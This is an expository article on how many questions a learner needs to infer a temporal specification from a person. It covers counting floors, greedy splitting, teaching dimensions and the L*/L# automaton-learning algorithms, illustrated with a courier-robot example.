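# How many questions it takes to learn a temporal specification from a person, and when to stop asking

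## Temporal specifications, kinds of question, and how questions are counted

A temporal specification is a rule about sequences of events, such as "deliver the parcel, and charge the battery before you do" or "never enter the loading bay". Engineers use these rules to verify software, monitor running systems and tell robots what counts as completing a task. Writing them in a formal language is hard, especially for people with no training in logic. Researchers have therefore built programs, called learners, that show a person examples of behaviour, ask questions about them, and work out the rule from the answers. Each answer takes the person some time and attention. But a count of answers is hard to interpret without knowing the form of the rules, the kind of question asked, and what the learner knew at the start.

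### Traces, automata and formulas

A courier robot, for example, might have three possible events: it charges its battery (c), reaches its goal (g), or crosses a hazard (h). A *trace* is a finite sequence of time steps, each listing the events that hold at that step. In general, several events can hold at once, but the courier has at most one per step, so "c, h, g" means that it charges, then crosses a hazard, then reaches the goal. A *specification* accepts some traces and rejects the rest, and the *target* is the specification the person has in mind.

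One way to write a specification down is as a *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA. This is a machine with finitely many states. It begins in a fixed initial state, and at each step the current state and the events of that step together determine the next state. If the machine ends the trace in an accepting state, it accepts the trace; otherwise it rejects it. For the rule "reach the goal and never cross a hazard", three states are enough:

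- *Travelling* is the initial state and is not accepting. Event g leads to Arrived and event h leads to Spoiled. After c, or a step in which nothing happens, the machine stays where it is.
- *Arrived* is the only accepting state. Event h leads to Spoiled, and anything else leaves the machine in place.
- *Spoiled* is not accepting, and no event leads out of it.

On the one-step trace "g", the machine moves from Travelling to Arrived and accepts. On "c, h, g", it first stays in Travelling, then moves to Spoiled at the hazard. It is still in Spoiled when the robot reaches the goal, so it rejects.

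The other common notation is linear temporal logic over finite traces, or *LTLf*. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) worked out its properties in detail in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. A formula combines event names with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that refer to time. "Next p" (X p) is true if there is a next step and p holds there. "Eventually p" (F p) is true if p holds now or at some later step, and "always p" (G p) is true if p holds at every step from now to the end. "p until q" (p U q) is true if q holds now or at some later step and p holds at every step before that one. The three-state machine above corresponds to the formula F g ∧ G ¬h, which means "eventually g, and always not h".

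*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) notes in its preliminaries that every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the same traces. Some DFAs, however, have no equivalent LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of traces with an even number of steps, which a two-state DFA can recognize but no LTLf formula can express. A learner that searches only among LTLf formulas will never find such a rule, however many questions it asks.

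Finite traces also change the meaning of some formulas. Over infinite time, "always eventually g" requires the robot to keep returning to the goal forever. On a finite trace with at least one step, it requires only that g hold at the last step, and so does "eventually always g". De Giacomo and Vardi consider only such traces. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, also allow the empty trace, on which the two formulas disagree. A learner therefore needs a question to distinguish them only if the empty trace is allowed, and the question must be about that trace.

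### What each kind of question demands

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defined the two classic kinds of question that any learner can ask, and illustrated them with poker. The concept to be learned is the set of pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a *membership query*, the learner shows one pair and asks whether it belongs to the set. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a description of the whole set and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the reply must include a counterexample, which is a pair that the description wrongly includes or leaves out.

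For temporal rules, a membership query shows a person a trace and asks whether that run would have been acceptable. The person can answer by picturing the run and deciding whether they would want it, without using formal logic. Angluin thought it reasonable to ask a domain expert to classify cases in this way, but noted that the learner has to produce a case the expert can judge. A convincing artificial X-ray of a tumour, for example, may be difficult to make. A run of a courier robot should be easier to draw or animate.

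She was more doubtful that an expert would answer equivalence queries correctly. To answer one, the person must read a formula, work out which traces it accepts, compare them with the traces they want, and construct a trace that exposes any mismatch. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people written rules for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether each rule guaranteed a win. Each participant judged 30 cases, choosing among three verdicts, and on average got 45% right. Presenting the rule as English text or a decision tree instead of the raw formula made no significant difference. Participants also leaned towards approval. They were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win, but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. This is the worse kind of error for a learner that depends on equivalence queries, because a mistaken "yes" ends the questioning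 with the wrong rule.

The 45% figure does not carry over directly, because the rules were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTLf that adds numerical thresholds and time windows, and the participants were predicting the outcome of a game, which is not quite the same as checking a rule against a wish of their own. But people also make mistakes with simpler logics. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students of applied logic and 29 researchers with prior exposure to linear temporal logic. They found errors in translating formulas into English, in translating English into formulas (the most common source of mistakes), and in deciding whether a printed trace satisfies a printed formula. The last task resembles a membership query but is harder in one respect, because a person answering a membership query judges the trace against their own intention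 and has no formula to interpret.

Designers of learners disagree about whether to use equivalence queries. Roy and Huang leave them out because they don't think non-experts can be expected to answer them. The learner in Camacho and McIlraith's *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (2019) uses only equivalence queries. It finds a smallest formula that fits the examples so far and proposes it. If there is a counterexample, the learner adds it to the examples and tries again. If it finishes after five questions, someone has checked five formulas and supplied four counterexamples, which is much more work than labeling five traces.

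A *comparison query* shows two traces and asks which is better. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023), the person can prefer either trace, call them equally good, or say that they cannot be compared. Answering again requires no knowledge of logic. But to learn anything from the answer, the learner has to assume that the person never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one.

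### Four rules for the courier

Suppose the courier's designers have narrowed the person's wish down to four possibilities. The person wants the robot to reach the goal, and may have either, both or neither of two further requirements: that it charge first, and that it stay clear of hazards.

| Candidate | Formula | Accepts "g"? | Accepts "c, h, g"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach g | F g | yes | yes |
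| 2. Reach g, with c before g | F g ∧ (¬g U c) | no | yes |
| 3. Reach g and never h | F g ∧ G ¬h | yes | no |
| 4. Both restrictions | F g ∧ (¬g U c) ∧ G ¬h | no | no |

The part ¬g U c reads "no goal until a charge", so the robot must charge before it first arrives.

These four rules are the *candidate class*, the set of specifications that the learner considers possible before asking any questions. The *version space* is the set of candidates that agree with every answer so far, so it starts as the whole class. If the person accepts "g", candidates 2 and 4 drop out. If the person then rejects "c, h, g", candidate 1 drops out, leaving candidate 3 as the target. Each of the four possible pairs of answers leaves exactly one candidate, so two labels always identify the target. One label is not always enough, because a yes or a no can only divide the four rules into two groups. *Queries Revisited*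 (Angluin, 2001) surveys general results of this kind for finite classes.

How many candidates an answer rules out depends on both the trace and the form of the question. All four candidates accept "c, g", so a label for that trace would rule out none of them. If the learner instead shows "g" and "c, h, g" side by side and the person prefers "g", the answer rules out only candidate 2, because it alone accepts the trace the person likes less and rejects the one they like more. Candidates 1 and 4 treat the two traces alike, and a person who holds either rule might prefer "g" because it is shorter. A reply of "equally good" would be more useful here, since it would leave only candidates 1 and 4. "Cannot be compared" would leave all four.

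Practical candidate classes are much larger. Roy and Huang take all formulas up to a chosen size (the number of operators and literals) and a chosen depth of nested temporal operators. For their largest targets, they generate as many as 5.1 million formulas. Using a class of any size assumes that the person's target is in it. If it isn't, the answers may eventually contradict every candidate, which at least reveals the error, or they may be consistent with a wrong candidate and give no sign that it is wrong.

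### What a count includes

A learner that asks the courier's owner about "g" and then "c, h, g" needs two answers whatever the target. Another learner might start with "h, g", a trace that only candidate 1 accepts. If the person says yes, the learner is done after one answer. If the person says no, three candidates remain, and the learner asks about "g". A yes identifies candidate 3, while a no means it must also ask about "c, h, g" to tell candidate 2 from candidate 4. This learner needs three answers in the *worst case*. If all four targets are equally likely, it needs 2.25 on *average*, so it is worse than the first learner on both measures. If candidate 1 has probability 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, the average falls to 1.5, which is better than the first learner's, although the worst case is still three. Neither measure is the right one in general. The worst-case count holds for every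 target in the class, while the average is accurate only if the assumed probabilities are.

Most of the theorems concern *query complexity*, the number of questions that the best possible learner needs for the hardest target. Experiments usually report averages over a list of test targets, which can be far from the worst case. Roy and Huang prove that, after its initial sample, their learner asks at most *n* − 1 questions, where *n* is the number of non-equivalent formulas in the class. When they ran it against a simulated teacher on 20 targets over unrestricted traces, it used 16.2 labels on average and never more than 32. Ten of the 16.2 were labels for random traces collected before the learner began choosing its own questions, so the same runs could be reported as needing about 16 answers or about 6. The total also excludes any labels used to test the final formula. Two papers may therefore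 report different numbers only because they count different labels. When a learner asks several kinds of question, a single total also hides how many of each it asked. Shah and colleagues assign separate weights to labels and comparisons and add up the weighted counts.

The number of questions also doesn't measure their length. Suppose one candidate requires g at step 50 and another requires it at step 51. A single label separates them, but someone has to read or watch a trace of at least 50 steps, because both candidates reject anything shorter. A learner can reduce this work by looking for the shortest trace on which two candidates differ, as one of Roy and Huang's search procedures does, but even the shortest such trace can be long.

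Query complexity counts the learner's questions and ignores the computing time between them, which is a considerable idealisation. Angluin pointed out that keeping an explicit list of all surviving candidates is infeasible in most domains, even where a strategy based on such a list would need few questions. For LTLf, even checking whether two formulas mean the same thing can take a lot of computation. De Giacomo and Vardi record that deciding whether one formula implies another is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Computing time can also vary independently of the number of questions. Roy and Huang built their version space in two ways, once by listing formulas and once with a solver for propositional logic. Both versions needed about 16 labels on average, but on the largest targets a run took 8.8 seconds with the list and 22.4 seconds with the solver,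 so the person answering would have done the same amount of work but waited longer with the solver.

### Knowing the target and knowing enough

Two labels identify the courier's target. But if the road past the charger is open and free of hazards, the robot can drive "c, g" without asking anything, because that trace is acceptable under all four candidates. If the charger is an hour's detour, or the only way to it crosses a hazard, the best route differs between candidates still in the version space, and an answer may be worth the interruption.

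The number of answers needed to identify the target depends on the candidate class and the kinds of question available. The number worth collecting before acting also depends on what the agent can do, how bad a mistake would be, and how burdensome it is to keep asking.

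## Bounds for any finite set of candidates: counting, splitting and teaching sets

Some limits on the number of questions depend only on how many candidates there are and which traces each one accepts. They therefore hold for every finite set of candidates, whether automata, formulas or rules in another notation. In what follows, *N* is the number of candidates, and candidates that accept the same traces count as one. We assume that the learner asks membership queries, the target is among the candidates, and the person answers correctly.

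### The counting floor

Any learner needs at least log₂ *N* yes/no questions in the worst case to tell *N* candidates apart. A learner's next question can depend only on the answers so far, so its possible questions form a tree that branches in two at each answer. If two candidates lead to the same leaf, the learner draws the same conclusion for both and is wrong about at least one. Each candidate therefore needs its own leaf. A tree that is *k* questions deep has at most 2ᵏ leaves, so *N* is at most 2ᵏ and *k* is at least log₂ *N*, rounded up to a whole number.

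For the courier's four rules, the lower bound is two questions, and the learner that asks about "g" and "c, h, g" meets it. For Roy and Huang's largest list, 5.1 million formulas, the lower bound is at most 23 questions and may be lower, because some of the formulas could be equivalent. Choosing questions at random barely helps. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017), a survey of the field, reports that a randomised learner that has to be right only three times out of four must still ask at least log₂ *N* − 1 questions.

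Roy and Huang prove an upper limit of *N* − 1 questions for their own learner, but the limit holds for any class. A learner that asks only about traces on which the remaining candidates disagree rules out at least one candidate with each answer. For a million candidates, the query complexity is between 20 and 999,999, depending on how evenly the available traces divide them.

Each question can split a set of candidate deadlines about evenly. Suppose the person wants the courier to reach the goal by some step between 1 and 1,000, and the learner has to find out which. It can show a run that first reaches the goal at step 501. If the person accepts the run, the deadline is 501 or later, and if not, it is 500 or earlier. Either answer leaves 500 candidates. Repeated halving finds the deadline in ten questions, the minimum for 1,000 candidates.

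### The one-trace family

Suppose the courier passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each. A complete route is a trace of length 10 over two letters, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. The person will accept either exactly one complete route or none, which gives 1,025 candidates. This is just over 2¹⁰, so the floor is 11 questions.

The worst case is 1,024 questions. Suppose the target is the rule that accepts nothing. The person answers "no" to every route, and each "no" removes only the candidate that accepts that route. After 1,023 answers, the rule that accepts nothing and the rule that accepts only the remaining route both fit, so the learner has to ask about that route too. Choosing the traces more cleverly can't help, because the complete routes are all alike and every candidate rejects traces of any other length. For routes of length *L*, the lower bound is *L* + 1 questions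 and the worst case is 2ᴸ.

If all 1,025 candidates are equally likely, the learner still needs about 513 questions on average. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) gives a broader family that also needs many questions on average. It contains every rule that accepts exactly *d* out of *m* examples, where *d* is at least 2 and *m* is at least 2*d*. If all of these rules are equally likely, no strategy averages fewer than *m*/8 questions. The average can be much lower when some candidates are more likely than others. If one route has a probability of 0.9, a learner that asks about it first will usually finish after one answer.

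An ordinary LTLf formula can express any of these rules by listing the ten turns in order and requiring the trace to end there. A DFA can do the same with 12 states, eleven to follow the route and one to absorb any mistake. Adding candidates to a class never reduces the worst-case number of queries, so learning any class of automata or formulas that includes the whole one-trace family takes at least 1,024 membership queries in the worst case.

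Other classes can be just as hard when the learner can only show recorded traces, but are easy when it can construct its own. Suppose the person either wants the courier to be at the goal at one particular step out of 1,024, and doesn't care about the other steps, or rejects every run. This again gives 1,025 candidates. If the learner can only show recorded runs in which the courier visits the goal once, each "no" removes one candidate and the worst case is 1,024 questions. If it can construct runs, it first shows one in which the courier is at the goal at every step. If the person accepts, each further question halves the number of possible steps by showing a run in which the courier is at the goal for half of them. The worst case is then 11 questions, which is the floor for 1,025 candidates. Bshouty begins his survey with the same method, which Robert Dorfman introduced in 1943 as a way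 to test soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood, so that one negative result cleared the whole group.

Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, study this difference in general. In one example, the candidates are straight lines that divide a plane into an accepted and a rejected side, and the learner has a fixed set of *n* points on a curve. A line can separate any one of these points from the rest, so a learner that can ask only about them may have to ask about nearly all of them. If it can ask about any point in the plane, it can locate the line by something like a binary search. This freedom doesn't help for intervals on a line, because the accepted interval may be so short that the learner can find it only by chance. The one-trace family resembles the intervals, since its learner could already ask about any trace. Wang and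 Dughmi conjecture, but do not prove, exactly which infinite classes benefit.

Like Angluin, Dasgupta worries about constructed examples, which can be "quite unnatural and therefore bewildering" to the person who has to judge them. Asking someone to approve a run in which the courier is at the goal for 512 selected steps and away for the others may be very informative but strange.

### Asking the trace that divides most evenly

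A learner could in principle find the best strategy by considering every possible first question, then every possible second question after each answer, and so on, but this is impractical for large classes. Bshouty cites a proof by Hyafil and Rivest that finding the smallest worst-case number of questions is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Most practical learners instead use some version of *greedy splitting*. At each step, the learner asks about the trace that divides the version space most evenly between "yes" and "no".

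If some candidates are more probable than others, the learner splits the probability as evenly as possible instead of the number of candidates. When the four rules in the courier example are equally probable, greedy splitting starts with "g" or "c, h, g", since each splits the rules two against two. If candidate 1 has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, "g" splits the probability 0.8 to 0.2, while "h, g" splits it 0.7 to 0.3, so greedy splitting starts with "h, g", which is also the better opening on average.

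A short proof, along the lines of one that Bshouty gives, bounds how far the strategy can fall short of the best one in the worst case. Let OPT be the number of questions that the best strategy needs for the hardest target, and let *m* be the number of candidates on the smaller side of the most even split available.

1. Whatever trace a learner shows, the answer may favour the larger side, and then at most *m* candidates drop out. This remains true later on, since a trace can't have more candidates on its smaller side after some of them have gone.
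2. The learner has to remove *N* − 1 wrong candidates in all, so even the best strategy may need (*N* − 1)/*m* questions. OPT is therefore at least (*N* − 1)/*m*, and *m* is at least (*N* − 1)/OPT.
3. The greedy question removes at least *m* candidates whatever the answer, so it removes at least a fraction 1/OPT of the wrong ones.
4. The same reasoning applies to the candidates that are left, because the best strategy for them needs no more than OPT questions. After *q* greedy questions, at most (*N* − 1)(1 − 1/OPT)^q wrong candidates remain. Once *q* reaches OPT × ln(*N* − 1), that number is below one, so there are none.

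Greedy splitting thus needs at most about ln *N* times as many questions as the best strategy. For a million candidates the factor is about 13.8, so where the best strategy needs 20 questions, greedy splitting needs no more than 277. According to Bshouty, no polynomial-time method can improve on the factor ln *N* by more than a vanishing amount unless P = NP. Even greedy splitting runs in time polynomial only in the number of candidates and the number of traces it considers, both of which can be enormous for temporal rules.

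Dasgupta proved that greedy splitting needs, on average, at most 4 ln *N* times as many questions as the best strategy when all the candidates are equally likely. With unequal probabilities, the factor is 4 ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the least likely candidate. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation for Uniform Decision Tree* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) tightened the bound for equal probabilities to 6 log *N* / log *C*, where *C* is the average number of questions that the best strategy needs. This confirmed a conjecture that Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom made in 1999.

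The difference between the two factors is largest for classes that take many questions to learn. With a million equally likely candidates, Dasgupta's factor is 55 for every class. Li and colleagues' factor is about 28 if the best strategy averages 20 questions, and 12 if it averages 1,000. They also constructed classes on which greedy splitting needs more questions than the best strategy by a factor of the same order as their bound, so a better analysis could improve only the constant.

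Greedy splitting can need more questions than the best strategy because it looks only one question ahead. Dasgupta describes candidates grouped into several tight clusters, where binary search is quick once the learner knows the right cluster. The questions that identify the cluster may divide the candidates less evenly than others do, so the greedy learner puts them off. Very unequal probabilities can widen the gap. In one of his examples with 201 candidates, the best strategy averages fewer than three questions and greedy splitting at least 50. The least likely candidate in that example has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰¹, and nobody's real beliefs about a courier would be that precise.

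All of these guarantees compare greedy splitting with the best strategy, which may itself need far more questions than the floor. In the one-trace family, greedy splitting is optimal but still needs 1,024 questions.

### Teaching sets

The one-trace family is hard because nothing short of all 1,024 labels proves that the person accepts no route. The idea of a proof made of labelled examples leads to a second lower bound. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, imagined a helpful teacher who knows the target and chooses examples to convey it. A *teaching set* for a candidate is a set of labelled traces that only this candidate fits. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever candidate is hardest to teach:

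teaching dimension = the maximum, over all candidates, of the size of that candidate's smallest teaching set.

The definition prevents the teacher and the learner from using a private code, such as showing the seventh trace in some list to mean the seventh candidate. The labels themselves must rule out every other candidate, so any learner that picks a candidate consistent with them arrives at the target.

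For the courier, these are smallest teaching sets:

| Target | Labelled traces that only this target fits | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach g | "h, g" yes | 1 |
| 2. Reach g, with c before g | "g" no; "c, h, g" yes | 2 |
| 3. Reach g and never h | "g" yes; "c, h, g" no | 2 |
| 4. Both restrictions | "g" no; "c, h, g" no | 2 |

The teaching dimension is therefore 2. In the one-trace family, a single "yes" is enough to teach any rule that accepts a route. The rule that accepts nothing needs all 1,024 "no" labels, because if any route were left unlabeled, the rule that accepts only that route would still be possible. The family's teaching dimension is therefore 1,024, or *N* − 1. Goldman and Kearns show that no class of *N* candidates can have a teaching dimension above *N* − 1, since one label is enough to rule out each candidate other than the target.

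In the worst case, a learner that asks membership queries needs at least as many questions as the teaching dimension. Suppose a learner always identifies the target, and the target is the candidate that is hardest to teach. When the learner stops, it has a list of traces with the person's answers. If a second candidate also fitted that list, the learner would have asked the same questions, received the same answers and reached the same conclusion with that candidate as the target, so it would have been wrong for one of the two. Therefore only the target fits the list, which makes the list a teaching set for the target. The list must be at least as long as the target's smallest teaching set, whose size is the teaching dimension.

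This argument gives the 1,024 for the one-trace family. It also applies to each target separately. For example, no learner can be certain after one label that the courier's rule is candidate 4, although one label can establish that it is candidate 1.

Each trace rules out the candidates that disagree with the target about it, and a smallest teaching set uses the fewest traces that together rule out every wrong candidate. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding such a set is equivalent to minimum set cover, which is NP-hard. A teacher that repeatedly picks the trace ruling out the most remaining candidates uses at most about ln *N* times the minimum number of traces.

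The teaching dimension can also greatly underestimate the number of questions. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class has the maximum teaching dimension, *N* − 1, removing one particular candidate reduces it to 1. In the one-trace family, that candidate is the rule that accepts nothing. Each of the remaining 1,024 candidates has a teaching set of size 1, but a learner that doesn't know the accepted route may need 1,023 "no" answers to identify it. The counting floor of 10 questions is also far too low.

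### The extended teaching dimension

*Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) dealt with this problem by also considering answers that match no candidate. A labelling assigns "yes" or "no" to every trace, whether or not some candidate assigns the same answers. A *specifying set* for a labelling is a set of traces such that at most one candidate agrees with the labelling on all of them. The *extended teaching dimension*, written *E* here, is the smallest number such that every labelling has a specifying set of at most that many traces.

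Without the rule that accepts nothing, the labelling that determines *E* in the one-trace family is "no" to everything. No candidate matches this labelling, but it takes 1,023 labels to leave at most one candidate that agrees with it. So *E* is 1,023, although the teaching dimension is 1. For the courier's four rules, *E* is at most 2 because "g" and "c, h, g" form a specifying set for every labelling. It is also at least 2, because *E* can never be smaller than the teaching dimension.

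*E* is a lower bound on membership queries. Suppose the answers follow the labelling that needs the largest specifying set. After *E* − 1 questions, the learner has asked about too few traces to form a specifying set, so at least two candidates agree with all the answers. The learner needs at least one more question to tell them apart.

Unlike the teaching dimension, *E* also gives an upper bound, by way of a majority vote:

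1. For every trace, let the candidates in the version space vote "yes" or "no", and record the majority. This produces a labelling of all traces, which need not match any candidate.
2. Find a specifying set for that labelling. It contains at most *E* traces. Ask the person about them one by one.
3. If every answer agrees with the majority, then by the definition of a specifying set only one candidate is left, and the learner is done.
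4. If an answer goes against the majority, at least half of the version space voted wrongly on that trace and drops out. The learner returns to step 1 with the candidates that remain.

Each round takes at most *E* questions and either identifies the specification or at least halves the version space, so the learner needs at most *E* × log₂ *N* questions. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) traces the technique to Hegedüs and cites Hellerstein, Pillaipakkamnatt, Raghavan and Wilkins (1996) for related ideas.

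Together with the counting floor, this means that the query complexity is at least the larger of *E* and log₂ *N*, and at most their product. A class of a million candidates with *E* = 5 needs at least 20 questions and at most 100. For the one-trace family, the upper bound is over 10,000, which is useless because *N* − 1 questions are always enough. The upper bound is informative only when *E* is much smaller than *N*.

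Combining the majority vote with even splitting lowers the bound by a factor of about log₂ *E*. In Bshouty's version, the learner asks about any trace that divides the version space reasonably evenly, and holds a vote only when there is no such trace. At that point, nearly all the candidates agree on any given trace, so an answer against the majority removes nearly all of them instead of half. Moshkov had already proved an upper bound of (*E* / log₂ *E*) × log₂ *N* + *E*. With a million candidates and *E* = 16, his bound is 96 questions, compared with 319 from the simple vote. He also found classes that need a number of questions of this order, so no bound in terms of *E* and *N* alone can be much lower.

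The theorem guarantees that a short series of questions exists whenever *E* is small, but a learner may not be able to compute it quickly, because finding the smallest specifying set is NP-hard.

### Synthesis guided by an oracle

Program synthesis poses the same problem. A synthesiser searches a class of programs for one that meets a requirement it can't inspect directly, so it queries an oracle, which may be a verification tool or a person. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, call this oracle-guided inductive synthesis and apply the teaching dimension to finite classes of programs. They state that when exactly one program is correct, a synthesiser needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension for the hardest target. They also prove, using set cover, that finding the smallest set of examples that leads a synthesiser to the correct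 program is NP-hard.

The lower bound holds when the synthesiser must reach its conclusion from examples alone. One such method looks for an input on which two programs that fit the examples so far behave differently, queries the oracle for the correct behaviour, and stops when no such input remains. At that point only one program fits the examples, so the examples form a teaching set. Roy and Huang's learner does much the same with temporal formulas and traces.

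Jha and Seshia also state the bound for equivalence queries, but it fails there. In the one-trace family, a learner can begin by proposing the rule that accepts nothing. If that is the target, the oracle says "yes" and the learner finishes without seeing an example, although the smallest teaching set contains 1,024. If it isn't, the only possible counterexample is the accepted route, which identifies the target. The proof doesn't allow for a "yes" answer, which identifies the target without being a labelled trace, so the examples collected by then need not form a teaching set. The underlying observation appears in Chase and Freitag's *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019), for classes of one-element sets: if the learner may guess the empty set, the teacher has to reveal the target.

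Chase and Freitag also prove a general upper bound for learners that use both membership and equivalence queries. It replaces log₂ *N* with the *Littlestone dimension*, the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes/no questions in which every path of answers fits some candidate. Zhou (2024), in *Query Learning Bounds for Advice and Nominal Automata*, gives a short proof that this dimension is never more than log₂ *N*. In the one-trace family it is 1, because no candidate accepts two different routes. The family is therefore easy to learn from someone willing and able to answer equivalence queries, but people tend to make mistakes when they check whole rules.

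Jha and Seshia leave open how large the teaching dimension is for most classes of programs that people want to synthesise. The general bounds they quote from Goldman and Kearns don't answer this. The upper bound is *N* − 1, which the one-trace family reaches. The lower bound is *d* / log₂ *N*, where *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the candidates label in every possible combination. Labelling *d* examples in every combination takes at least 2ᵈ candidates, so this bound is never more than 1, and every class with at least two candidates already has a teaching dimension of at least 1. Useful values have to come from the structure of the particular class, as they do for automata and temporal formulas.

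### The teacher knows the target

A small teaching dimension means that someone who knows the target can convey it with few examples, but a learner has to find those examples without knowing the target. If the person will accept exactly one of the 1,024 routes, a teacher can show that route, while a learner that picks ten routes at random has about a 1% chance of including it. The extended teaching dimension accounts for this search, so it is 1,023 here, while the teaching dimension is 1.

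The obvious remedy is to let the person choose some of the runs. Jha and Seshia's framework allows a query that asks for a positive example, which for a temporal rule is a run the person would accept. In the one-trace family, the reply identifies the rule, even if the reply is that no such run exists. But producing a run takes more effort than judging one, and the person may not be a good teacher in Goldman and Kearns's sense. A good teacher knows which alternatives the learner is considering and picks an example that rules them out. The courier's owner, asked for an acceptable run, might well offer the uninformative "c, g", and the learner would still have to ask both of its questions.

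## How many questions identify an automaton

Ten-state DFAs can express too many rules to list, but a learner can identify the right one with a number of questions that grows only with the square of the number of states. It does this by finding the machine's states one at a time. A state is all that the machine retains of the trace so far, so two partial traces must lead to different states if some continuation is acceptable after one and unacceptable after the other. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, this test is enough to distinguish all the states the learner needs. If we group partial traces that have the same acceptable continuations, the smallest DFA for the rule has exactly one state per group.

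*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm based on this idea. L* uses both membership and equivalence queries, and most later methods are variations on it.

### L* on the courier's rule

Suppose the owner wants the courier to reach the goal and never cross a hazard. The smallest DFA for this rule has three states, Travelling, Arrived and Spoiled. This time the learner starts without a list of four candidates and knows only that exactly one of the events c, g and h happens at each step, and that some DFA expresses the rule.

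L* keeps a table in which each row is a partial trace, each column is a continuation, and each entry is the person's answer for the row followed by the column. Some rows represent states. The other rows extend these by one event, to find out which state each event leads to. The table starts with one state row, the empty trace, and one column, the empty continuation.

1. The learner asks about the empty trace, "c", "g" and "h". The person accepts only "g". That makes 4 questions.
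2. The row for "g" differs from the row for the empty trace, so "g" must lead to a second state. The learner makes it a state row and asks about "g, c", "g, g" and "g, h". The person accepts the first two. The total is now 7.
3. Every extension now matches a state row, so the learner can build a machine with two states. In this machine, g leads to the accepting state and h leads back to the start, so it accepts any run that has reached the goal since its last hazard. The learner proposes it in an equivalence query. The person says no and offers the counterexample "h, g", which the machine accepts although the run crossed a hazard.
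4. L* adds the counterexample and its beginning, "h", as state rows. Their extensions need five new labels, all of them "no". The total is 12.
5. The rows for the empty trace and for "h" look the same, but the person accepts "g" and rejects "h, g". The continuation g therefore tells them apart, and L* adds it as a second column. Filling the column takes nine more labels, which brings the total to 21.
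6. The table now has three different kinds of row, shown below. The learner proposes the corresponding machine in a second equivalence query, and the person says yes.

| Partial trace | With nothing added | With g added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | yes | Travelling |
| "g" | yes | yes | Arrived |
| "h" | no | no | Spoiled |

The person has labelled 21 traces, judged two complete machines and supplied one counterexample.

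Five of the labels were unnecessary, because L* made a state row of "h, g", which leads to the same state as "h", and then asked about its extensions. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire avoided these questions by locating the step at which the hypothesis goes wrong. Their learner takes the counterexample, replaces its first few steps with the state row that the hypothesis assigns to them, and asks about the result. Replacing no steps gives the person's answer for the counterexample and replacing all of them gives the hypothesis's opposite answer, so the answer must change somewhere in between. Repeated halving finds the place in about log₂ *m* questions for a counterexample of length *m*. In "h, g", the hypothesis treats "h" like the empty trace, and replacing "h" changes the answer from no to yes, so the learner needs only the continuation "g". On the courier's rule, it finishes with 16 labels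 and the same two equivalence queries.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#, an algorithm that needs 14 labels. L# stores the answers in a tree instead of a table and tracks which partial traces are *apart*, meaning that the same continuation has already received different answers after each. Because the person accepts "g, c", that trace cannot lead to Travelling or Spoiled, so L# does not need to ask about "g, c, g". A table needs that label because every row must have an entry in every column.

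### Bounds in states, letters and counterexample length

Let *n* be the number of states in the smallest DFA for the target, *k* the number of letters (the different things that can happen in one step), and *m* the length of the longest counterexample.

L* needs at most *n* − 1 counterexamples, and each can add *m* state rows, so the table has at most *n* + *m*(*n* − 1) state rows. Each state row has *k* extensions, and the table never needs more than *n* columns, so it has at most (*k* + 1) × *n* × (*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) entries. This is of the order *kn*²*m*, the bound that *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives for L*. The paper also gives a bound of *n* equivalence queries.

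With Rivest and Schapire's improvement, the table has only one state row per state. *DFA learning*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, gives a limit of (*k* + 1)*n*² labels to fill such a table, plus about log₂ *m* for each counterexample. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so there are at most *n* − 1 of them, and the total is of the order *kn*² + *n* log *m*. Vaandrager and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for L#. The figure of *n* − 1 equivalence queries often given for these algorithms excludes the last query, whose answer is yes.

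A bound "of the order" *kn*² could hide a large constant. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, worked out the constants for L# and checked the proof in Agda, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. L# needs at most

(*k* + 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1) × ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1

questions, counting both kinds together. Wissmann's theorem is about Mealy machines, which produce an output at every step. A DFA fits this description if the output is whether the trace so far is acceptable, though the learner then needs one extra question about the empty trace. Most of the total comes from finding where the transitions lead. There are *kn* of them, and each may need one label to observe its output and up to *n* more to rule out wrong destinations.

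For the courier's rule, with *n* = 3, *k* = 3 and *m* = 2, the bound is 53 questions, or 54 with the empty trace. The run above took 16, including the two equivalence queries. For a rule with ten states, eight letters and counterexamples of up to 20 steps, L# needs at most 1,046 questions, while the bound for L* is 17,100 labels. Doubling the maximum counterexample length would raise the L# bound by 11 and the L* bound by 16,200.

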